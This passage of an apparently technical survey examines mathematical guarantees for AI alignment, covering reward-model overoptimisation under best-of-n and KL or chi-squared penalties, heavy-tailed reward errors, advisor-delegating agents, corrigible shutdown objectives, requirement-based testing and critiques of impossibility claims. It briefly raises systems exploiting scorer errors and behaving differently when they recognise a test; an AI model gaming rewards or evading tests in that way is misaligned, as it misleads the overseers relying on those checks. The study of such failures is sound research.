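Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned score on the reference policy's replies. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any n, there is a case in which best-of-n has regret of order ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the reference policy covers the good replies well.

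An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose almost every reply is equally good and correctly scored, but one reply in n is bad, and the scorer overrates it by ε√n, just enough to rank it first. The mean squared error is (1/n) × ε²n, or ε², as required. Best-of-n draws at least one such reply about 63% of the time and then loses about ε√n. With ε = 0.01, the expected loss is about 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.32 at n = 2,500.

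But if n is small, the sample may not contain a good reply. Huang and colleagues show that choosing n well reduces regret to about the order of ε^(2/3) when coverage is good, and that in some cases no n does better. For ε = 0.01 this is roughly 0.05, although the error itself would allow a loss as low as about 0.01. Best-of-n can get close to 0.01 under the stricter condition that no reply is much more common under the policy it is compared with than under the reference policy. Even then, someone has to pick the right n, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

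### What a KL penalty lets through

The KL penalty used in RLHF limits the average logarithm of how much more likely each reply becomes. If learned scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has weight β, no reply becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before. For β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. The same factor limits the growth in any harm that the scores miss. A weaker penalty allows higher scores but makes these limits much looser.

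When scores have no upper limit, there may be no guarantee that the loss is limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned score as the true value plus an error and study how often the error is extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

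Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then have a one-in-a-million chance and average 2,000, so raising their probability to 1% adds about 20 points to the overall average, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Further out in the tail, the same gain requires even less divergence. Scores above a million have a one-in-a-trillion chance, and raising their probability to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 20 points, with a KL divergence of 0.00015.

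The policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. If these extreme scores come from errors and true values are not heavy-tailed, people gain nothing. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), each of the two changes would need a KL divergence of about 10, and producing these rare outputs wouldn't be worthwhile.

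Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent of the true value, both are light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. The proof requires independence, which they think real reward models probably violate. If a scorer overrates long replies, for example, its errors depend on length, which is also related to quality.

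A quantiliser that picks from the top fraction q accepts only scores above some threshold, a rule Kwa and colleagues also analyse. When the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to that of the reference policy, although the 1/q limit on hidden cost still holds.

The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores and low KL divergence exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, since it may produce a different policy that also scores well. Clipping the scores to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it would not help with scorer B, whose mistake lies within the normal range.

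Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best example they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the language model it started from and would gain only about 0.02 points. Both reward models are small and old, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

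### Penalising large changes more heavily

A *chi-squared penalty* squares the change in likelihood instead of taking its logarithm. The penalty equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage value defined earlier, so it directly limits C, the quantity used to convert average error into a bound on loss.

The best policy under this penalty gives each reply the probability

π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

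where r̂ is the learned score, β is the weight of the penalty and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reply's probability now grows in proportion to its score above the cut-off, and replies below the cut-off disappear. If scores run from 0 to 1, it follows that no reply becomes more than 1 + 1/β times as likely.

A reference policy might give a worthless reply once in a million times, and that reply might score 1 while all others score 0. With β = 0.05, a KL penalty would let the reply's probability rise to 99.8%, while a chi-squared penalty of the same weight would let it rise only to 21 in a million.

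This comparison is a little unfair because the two weights are in different units. A KL penalty with β of about 0.33 would also hold the worthless reply to 21 in a million, but this stronger penalty holds back good replies too. Suppose a good reply makes up 5% of the reference policy's output and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The KL penalty raises its share to just over half, while the chi-squared penalty raises it to 100% with the same limit on the worthless reply.

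Huang and colleagues apply this penalty when the system answers, without retraining it. The system draws n replies to estimate the cut-off, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight in the formula. With the right β, regret is of order ε√C, where C is the coverage value of the comparison policy. This matches their lower bound for every method, up to a constant factor. The guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Earlier work had reached the same guarantee with a chi-squared penalty during training.

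For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the chi-squared method loses about 0.1, and best-of-n with the best choice of n loses about 0.2. The chi-squared method needs about 1,000 samples, roughly twice as many as best-of-n. It also needs a β that depends on ε and C, neither of which developers know exactly.

Huang and colleagues report that in some cases a KL penalty fails to give this guarantee at any weight. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, show that a KL penalty can give the guarantee when errors are normally distributed. Their method adds random noise to each score before picking the highest, which protects the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. As n grows, the resulting policy approaches the one a KL penalty would produce. The case against KL penalties therefore depends on errors that are not normally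 distributed.

The noise increases the computation required, because the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the reward range divided by the size of the noise. For a range of 5 and noise of size 1, Jain and colleagues estimate that the long-run improvement with n starts only above about 10,000 samples.

### Marking down uncertain scores

A penalty on the whole policy treats a rare excellent reply the same as a rare worthless one if they have the same score. Under *pessimism*, the system instead subtracts from each reply's score an estimate u(y) of how wrong that score could be, then picks the reply with the highest reduced score.

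If the true error on every reply y is at most u(y), the regret is at most 2u(y*), where y* is the reply with the highest true value. The chosen reply is worth at least its reduced score, which is at least the reduced score of y*. That score is at most 2u(y*) below the true value of y*. Large errors on other replies don't weaken this bound as long as u is large there too. Scorer B would cause no regret if u were 1 for its worthless reply and 0 for the rest.

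Limiting the loss this way depends on estimating u. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical replies. They expect it to reproduce those features poorly on unusual replies, so they use its error as the estimate of uncertainty.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter language model. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. With pessimism added, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. They argue that penalties on the whole policy, such as the chi-squared penalty, are too conservative because they also block better replies that are slightly unusual.

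The reward model looks worse in their results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They had trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. At n = 512, accuracy was 1.7% when they picked replies by the reward model alone, 22.1% by lowest uncertainty alone, and 11.0% by both together. Much of the benefit on these tasks came from preferring typical replies, whatever their score.

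Because of that preference, the method also marks down unusual but correct solutions. It misses mistakes about ordinary replies, such as scorer B's, because those replies are too common to look uncertain. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting where the true reward is a weighted sum of features.

### How much optimisation is enough?

All these methods have a setting that determines how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues' theorem on the information an objective needs implies that a capable optimiser can do worse than no optimiser. They also prove a companion result, which they call Goldilocks' Law.

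They start with a random choice among the best *uninformed* policies, which contain no information about the environment or about what people want. The system then maximises

λ × (expected learned reward) − KL divergence from the starting mixture

where λ measures optimisation pressure. Suppose there is some chance that these uninformed policies differ in true value. The theorem then says that, for any positive number of bits K, however small, there is a learned objective containing at most K bits about human preferences, and a pressure λ above zero, for which people do better on average than under any uninformed policy.

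When λ is tiny, optimisation changes the true value by λ times the covariance between learned and true value across the starting policies. If the two are positively correlated, however weakly, a little optimisation therefore raises the true value.

For scorer B, with the evenly spread values used above and a KL penalty, average true value rises from 0.45 at λ = 0 to 0.78 at λ = 10, then falls to 0.11 at λ = 50. The system gives the worthless reply 2.4% of the time at λ = 10 and 87% of the time at λ = 50.

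But the theorem proves only that a useful setting exists. It gives no way to find λ and no lower limit on the improvement, which could be too small to notice. It also does not cover every learned objective, since one that is negatively correlated with the true objective makes things worse from the start. To find the peak for scorer B, a developer would have to measure true value at several settings, because the learned score rises throughout.

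Stopping at the peak also means giving up whatever a stronger system could have achieved with a better objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that the system keep learning what people want while it operates. It could then ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and people could respond to what they see it doing.

### Asking people during operation

Learning during operation is dangerous when some mistakes can't be undone. If one of two unmarked levers in the warehouse permanently wrecks the machinery, a robot can't safely find out which one by trying them.

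In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) studies an agent that can hand any decision to a human advisor. The advisor only has to avoid all catastrophic actions, which permanently lower the value the agent can achieve, and have at least some small fixed probability of taking a nearly optimal action.

Suppose the advisor in the warehouse never pulls the dangerous lever and pulls the useful one on 5% of their turns. Once the robot has seen the advisor pull a lever, it knows that the lever is safe. After 100 turns by the advisor, the chance that the robot hasn't seen them pull the useful lever is 0.6%. Once it has, it can pull that lever every time, so it ends up doing far better than the advisor.

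Kosoy's agent applies the same principle to a list of possible environments. It acts by itself only when the advisor might have taken the same action in every environment it has not ruled out. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent learns something about which environment it is in from each delegation, so the expected number of delegations is bounded.

Total regret over n steps grows no faster than n^(3/4), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Ignoring the constant, which the theorem doesn't specify, the average loss is at most 0.1 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.01 over 100 million. A quantiliser's average loss doesn't shrink in this way, because its deliberate randomness causes the same loss at every step.

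In this version, the agent observes the true reward directly, so the theorem is about learning the environment safely, not about a wrong objective. The model allows *corrupt* states, in which the reward signal and the advisor become unreliable, but the advisor must know how to avoid them. An earlier result by Kosoy is closer to the problem of learned objectives, because only the advisor sees the reward. Its bound is better, of order n^(2/3), but it requires the advisor to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action.

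Both theorems make strong assumptions about people. Kosoy calls the requirement on the advisor unrealistic for humans and points out that it rules out the most important use, preventing catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. The guarantee would not hold if the advisor sometimes pulled the wrong lever by accident. The method also takes up people's time, and the agent never takes an action the advisor would never take, even if that action would be better.

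### Guaranteeing less

A guarantee can also cover only part of what people want, such as being able to correct a system or switch it off. A system that lets people do this is called *corrigible*. Nayebi, who proved the bounds on agreement discussed earlier, also proves a guarantee for corrigibility.

In Nayebi's design, the objective has separate parts for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on the rest of the world, and doing the task. The weights rank these parts strictly, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of the others.

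A simplified version with two parts shows why this tolerates error. Suppose the task is worth between 0 and 1 point, and obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 10. Refusing can gain at most 1 point and loses 10, so the system obeys even if its task objective is completely wrong. Obeying still scores highest if the part that scores obedience is also wrong, as long as it is off by less than 4.5 points in every case.

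Nayebi proves that the full design is exactly corrigible in a single-round model of the shutdown decision. Nayebi also bounds the probability that the system breaks any of the safety rules over many steps, when each part is learned to within a given mean squared error and the planner is slightly suboptimal. But mean squared error is an average, so the system may still fail to recognise a shutdown instruction in a form that is rare in its training data.

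A corrigible system shuts down even if the person at the switch has made a mistake, and it won't do useful work that has large side effects. Corrigibility also leaves the task objective as faulty as before. If the warehouse robot's task objective rewards it for waiting in the corridor, the robot will still wait there until someone notices and corrects it.

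## What would a proved bound show about a real system?

A proof that a system will obey its off switch applies to a real system only if that system meets the proof's assumptions, and the same is true of every bound on loss. Before relying on a bound, a developer needs to know what it limits, which cases it covers, how much confidence it justifies and what it assumes.

If loss is measured from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.001 on the average loss still allows a total loss once in 1,000 uses, while a bound of 0.001 on the chance of catastrophe allows a loss just short of catastrophe in every use. So ε-alignment and the (ε, δ) definition aren't interchangeable.

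At 95% confidence, an unsafe system has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a system that passed is safe. If 90 of 100 candidate systems are unsafe, four or five of them may pass along with the 10 safe ones, and nearly a third of the systems that pass will be unsafe.

### Testing on requirements the system hasn't seen

In ordinary learning theory, a guarantee compares a system's performance on its training examples with its performance on new examples of the same kind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend this from examples to objectives in a framework they call *Aligned-PAC*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

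Developers describe what they want through many separate requirements, each with a loss function, a distribution of cases and a threshold for acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it hits something in hazardous situations. The car gets no credit for doing better than a threshold, so smoother driving on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions. Developers can also give the hazard requirement a large weight, even if hazards are rare on real roads.

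The developers train the system on some requirements and then ask whether it also meets others from the same population. Let r be the system's average loss on a requirement and τ the threshold. The *mis-alignment gap* is

(average of max(r − τ, 0)² over the whole population) − (the same average over the training requirements)

If a system has a small gap and does well on the training requirements, it also does well on the population. A small gap alone proves little, because a system that fails training and new requirements equally has a gap of zero.

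To estimate the gap, a tester draws fresh requirements from the population and an equal number from the training set, then runs the system on a few new cases for each. For an accuracy of ε with confidence 1 − δ, the paper's simplest method needs 8 log(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, with 1/ε cases for each requirement drawn. It makes no assumption about the system's size or how it learned. At 95% confidence, the numbers are:

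| Accuracy | Fresh requirements | Cases in total | Violation on every new requirement that could still look like zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,506 | 70,120 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 14,023 | 560,920 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 350,563 | 70 million | 0.10 |

The last column follows from the definition, which squares violations and so makes an accuracy of 0.1 much coarser than it seems. Suppose every requirement allows a 5% failure rate, and the system meets all its training requirements but fails 35% of the time on every new one. The violation is 0.30, but squaring it gives a gap of only 0.09, which is below 0.1, so a test with 70,120 cases could measure a gap of zero.

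A second method needs a number of cases that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can have a better rate. But with the sample sizes in their proof, the second method needs about 4 million cases for an accuracy of 0.1, and it needs fewer cases than the simple method only at accuracies finer than about 0.0015.

A pass-or-fail certificate requires less testing. The tester accepts the system only if it meets every sampled requirement. With 600 requirements and 35 cases for each (21,000 cases in all), a pass shows with 95% confidence that the system exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of the population.

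The margin of 0.1 is too loose for dangerous behaviour, since a car that hit something in 9% of hazardous situations would be within it. With a margin of 0.001, the general formula requires about 347,000 cases for each requirement. If a requirement allows no failures, 693 cases are enough, because a single failure shows that the system doesn't meet it.

These guarantees also require developers to finish the system before testing it. If they test 20 unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, and keep any that passes, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Every revision therefore needs fresh requirements or a stricter test.

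### What the population leaves out

The certificate covers only what the chosen requirements represent, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves stress. The imaginary fleet of cars that locked out its passengers and drove at exactly the legal speed would meet any number of requirements about accidents, smoothness and speed. Adding thousands of near-duplicates of those requirements would lengthen the test without covering the missing requirement.

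The weight each requirement has in the population also matters. If requirements about locked doors carry one ten-thousandth of the total weight, a system can violate all of them and stay well within the 1% that the certificate allows. Average error has the same weakness with rare replies.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and look for missing ones by studying the failures of candidate models. They warn that this agent and the system under test may share blind spots. An agent that changes its requirements in response to the system's behaviour would also need a different analysis, because the theorems assume a fixed population.

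It is still an open question how many requirements a system must train on before it can be expected to meet new ones. The paper does give a method for meeting the training requirements. The method trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models violated. The finished system picks one of these models at random for each use.

The guarantee can require a very large number of models. Suppose there are 1,000 training requirements and, however the method weights them, training finds a model whose weighted loss is at least 0.1 below the weighted threshold. The theorem then requires about 32,000 models to meet every requirement with 95% confidence. It also assumes that a single model could meet all the requirements by some margin, which may be false if people ask for incompatible things.

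### Questions that reveal an objective

With more assumptions, a tester can examine a robot's objective instead of sampling its behaviour. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always takes the best action under its learned reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows. The tester can then show alignment by checking that, in every state, the truly best action scores strictly higher under the robot's weights than any worse action.

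The word "strictly" excludes a robot that gives every feature a weight of zero. Under those weights, every policy is optimal, including the truly best one, so the robot may do anything.

For the warehouse robot, let p be its reward for a step of packing and w its reward for a step of waiting in the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a working door, going straight in earns 9p, while waiting for one step and then going in earns w + 8.1p. The robot is aligned if p is positive and w is less than 0.9p, which is true of the learned objective that gave 1 point for packing and half a point for waiting. If the door opens on only one attempt in 20, w has to be below about 0.31p and the same objective fails, so a certificate from the first environment does not guarantee alignment in the second.

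The tester can learn the weights by asking for them directly, by asking for the rewards or long-run values of enough states, or by asking the robot to choose between routes. In one small grid world, a robot should reach a goal worth 50 points while avoiding water. It loses 1 point for each ordinary cell it crosses and 50 for each water cell. The tester can verify any robot there with two questions, which check that it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells and prefers ordinary cells to water.

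If the tester can see only the robot's actions, no finite test is conclusive, so Brown and colleagues compared ways of choosing which states to check. In random grid worlds, checking actions along the most informative routes was nearly perfect. A shorter test, which checked only the states where a choice revealed most about the reward, passed more misaligned robots.

People usually can't write down their own reward function, so an approximate test estimates one from their choices between routes, then keeps only the questions whose answers differ in estimated value by at least ε. In the driving simulation, collecting more than 50 choices improved accuracy very little. With real people's choices, accuracy was 72%, which is far too low for a safety certificate.

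A large language model probably doesn't meet the conditions for an exact test. Nobody has a complete list of the features that determine its choices, and its answers about what it prefers don't necessarily predict what it does.

### Which objectives can a system learn at all?

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study the more basic question of when a system can learn to choose acceptable replies at all. In their model, every reply is either good or bad. For each training prompt, the learner sees k replies from the reference policy, with correct labels. It then gets k replies to a new prompt and has to pick a good one.

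The reference policy must produce good replies at least some fixed share of the time. If that share is 10%, a sample of 37 replies includes a good one about 98% of the time.

The learner starts with a class of candidate objectives that includes the true one. Given d pairs of replies, each pair answering one prompt, there are 2^d ways to label one reply in each pair good and the other bad. The *alignment dimension* of the class is the largest d for which the class contains all 2^d labelings of some set of d pairs. Knowing the labels for some of those pairs then rules out no labeling of the others. The theorem is that a learner can reach an arbitrarily low error rate with a finite amount of data if and only if this dimension is finite.

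The definition leaves out distinctions that don't affect the choice. Suppose an assistant can respond to any prompt either by admitting that it doesn't know or by giving a standard guess. Admitting ignorance is always acceptable, but the guess is acceptable only for some prompts, with no pattern. No finite sample can reveal which guesses are acceptable, so the learner can't recover the true objective. The alignment dimension is still zero, because the learner can pick the admission whenever it is among the sampled replies. If they contain only the guess and at least one of them is acceptable, the guess must be acceptable.

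The common method of fitting a reward model to training labels and returning a reply with the highest score can fail even on this easy problem. A model that fits every label may still rate all unseen replies as acceptable, in which case both replies get the same score and the method may return the bad one. Assuming the worst about uncertain replies works here, but it fails on a slightly harder problem in which the two replies swap roles on one unknown prompt. On a new prompt, the learner can't rule out that either reply is bad, so it rejects both.

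Hanneke and colleagues use a tournament instead. They train a program to compare a good reply with a bad one, then apply it to every pair in the sample and return the reply with the most wins. If the program correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad reply, each good reply beats all the bad ones and a bad reply can beat only other bad ones, so the winner is good.

Real reward models have a finite dimension, but it could be very large. A class needs at least 2^d different objectives to have dimension d, so reward models that fit in b bits have a dimension of at most b. The number of labelled prompts that guarantees success grows roughly as k²d/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters could have a dimension of up to 16 billion. At that dimension, with k = 37 and ε = 0.05, the expression exceeds 400 trillion prompts, before constants and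 logarithms.

The actual dimension may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show how to calculate it for a neural network. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the true objective is outside the class, which is one source of an error floor.

### Excluding rare catastrophes by testing

Even a system that has learned well may fail once in a million uses. Under the sampling guarantee described earlier, n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system that fails more often than that has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

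Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that society will demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion from the most powerful systems. At 1,000 decisions a second, a system with that rate would still fail every 11.6 days on average. To confirm that rate, a test would need 3 billion decisions without a failure, which the system could produce in 35 days. A person spending a minute on each decision would need 5,700 years to judge them all.

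Testing a stricter target takes longer still. Showing that such a system will fail at most once a year on average takes three years' worth of decisions without a failure. Running many copies in parallel helps only if their trials are independent.

Safety engineers often require larger accidents to be rarer, and Yao expresses this as F × N^α ≤ k, where F is the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill N people and α is at least 1. With α = 1, an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the tester needs ten times as many clean trials. With α = 2, the tester needs 100 times as many.

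The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three million prompts generated from 300 templates may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. Users who look for harmful replies will find them more often than random testing does. The system can also select for such replies without anyone intending it. If the reward model overrates a rare dangerous reply, best-of-1,000 sampling can make that reply nearly 1,000 times as common. A test therefore has to cover the finished system. It can still mislead if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a possibility that Yao also raises.

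Knowing where failures occur can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a car causes serious accidents only in a certain kind of hazard, which it meets on one trip in 10,000. If it passes 300 tests in such hazards, its failure rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence, which means fewer than one serious accident per million trips. Showing the same thing on ordinary trips would take 3 million of them. This approach works only if testers have identified every relevant hazard, know how common each one is, and can reproduce the hazards faithfully.

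### Are safe systems too rare to find?

Yao goes well beyond saying that testing takes a lot of resources, and claims in a preprint that safe, highly capable AI is mathematically impossible, partly because safe systems have *measure zero* among all possible settings of a neural network's parameters. A set has measure zero if a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing in it, as a dart has zero probability of landing exactly on an infinitely thin line.

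In the proof, each network has a safety margin, roughly its distance from unsafe behaviour, and is robustly safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao argues that a small change to the parameters can always reduce the margin and so make the network unsafe.

This works only if the margin is exactly ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.15. The proof assumes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so every sufficiently close setting also has a margin above 0.1. These safe settings fill a small ball around the network, which has positive volume. So Yao's theorem is false if any network has a margin strictly above ε.

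The preprint's own simulation doesn't support the theorem either. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard threshold. Yao presents this as evidence that such policies are extremely rare, but random search would find one about once in 270 attempts. If they formed a set of measure zero, it would essentially never find one. The result doesn't directly refute the theorem, because the simulation used policies much simpler than neural networks and a different measure of hazard.

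The parameter settings that make a system perfectly safe, with no error, may well have measure zero. That would matter little for training, which only has to get close to them. Suppose a system has three parameters, x, y and z, and is perfectly safe only when x and y are both zero. These settings form a line, which has no volume. If the loss is x² + y², gradient descent with a suitable step size halves the distance to the line at every step, so a system that starts at a distance of 1 is within a millionth of the line after 20 steps.

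Yao's further theorem, that a training path almost never meets the safe set, assumes that the set is extremely thin and that the path is generic. In the example, the loss pulls the path towards the line, and a system very near the line loses almost nothing even without reaching it.

Another of Yao's results, a permanent floor on risk, assumes that every imperfectly safe system has at least some minimum risk of catastrophe. This assumption already rules out a series of systems whose risk approaches zero.

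Yao also counts possible behaviours. If only one function of ten yes-or-no inputs is safe, it is one of about 10³⁰⁸. A correct design can be that rare and still be easy to find, because engineers don't pick functions at random. The function that checks whether two five-bit numbers are equal is just as rare, and engineers have no trouble building circuits for it.

### Proving safety against a specification

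A proof can sometimes cover every input to a system that is too complex to test exhaustively. If it is proved that a railway's signals never let two trains into the same section of track at once, nobody has to test every combination of switches to rule out a collision there.

Yao shows that such proofs can be hard to find. Yao turns a logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a system that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. Proving that the system is always safe then means proving that the formula is always true, and no one knows a method that does this quickly in every case.

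The difficulty persists if the verifier may tolerate a small error rate, as long as that rate is below 2^(−m). This threshold falls as m grows, and at m = 30 it is already slightly below one in a billion. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion for larger systems, although Yao claims that it does for any sufficiently complex system. About 3 billion random trials could check whether a system meets that tolerance, whatever the value of m.

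The result also concerns a verifier that has to handle every possible system. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable optimiser will seek out the inputs on which it fails. That is a good reason to check every input to a given system, but developers don't need a method that works on every system. They can choose a design that is easier to verify, which Yao lists among the possible ways forward.

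In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme of this kind, called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification in the model. Such a proof is attractive because it can cover dangerous situations too rare to turn up in any practical number of tests.

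How much it shows about the real world depends on two further quantities. Let p be the proved limit on the chance of violating the specification in the model. Suppose the model's probability for any event is within q of the real one, and let c be the chance that the system harms people while meeting the specification. The real chance of harm is then at most

p + q + c

If p is one in a billion, q is 1% and c is 0.1%, the total is about 1.1%. Reducing p to one in a trillion would make no visible difference.

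No proof can establish c, because c depends on whether the specification captures what people would regard as harm. Yao goes further and argues that a rule such as "don't manipulate humans" has no complete specification, so a verifier is like an auditor who must certify compliance with "the law" without knowing which country's law applies. Yao also considers machine learning circular, because developers use it when they can't list all the rules, but teaching the rules safely would require examples that only a complete list could supply.

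The problem is less circular than this suggests. People can often recognise a harmful act without a list of all harmful acts, and systems learn from such judgements, although nothing guarantees that the systems will generalise correctly. Partial specifications are useful too. An engineer can state precisely that a robot arm must stop when someone comes within a metre of it, and a proof that the arm follows this rule limits one kind of injury even if the robot's other objectives remain faulty.

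Developers could include a proved bound in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case would need evidence for q and c as well as the proof of p. If people reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen episodes of real use and found no harm, then by the 3/n rule c would be at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the reviewers can recognise the harm and that later use resembles those episodes.
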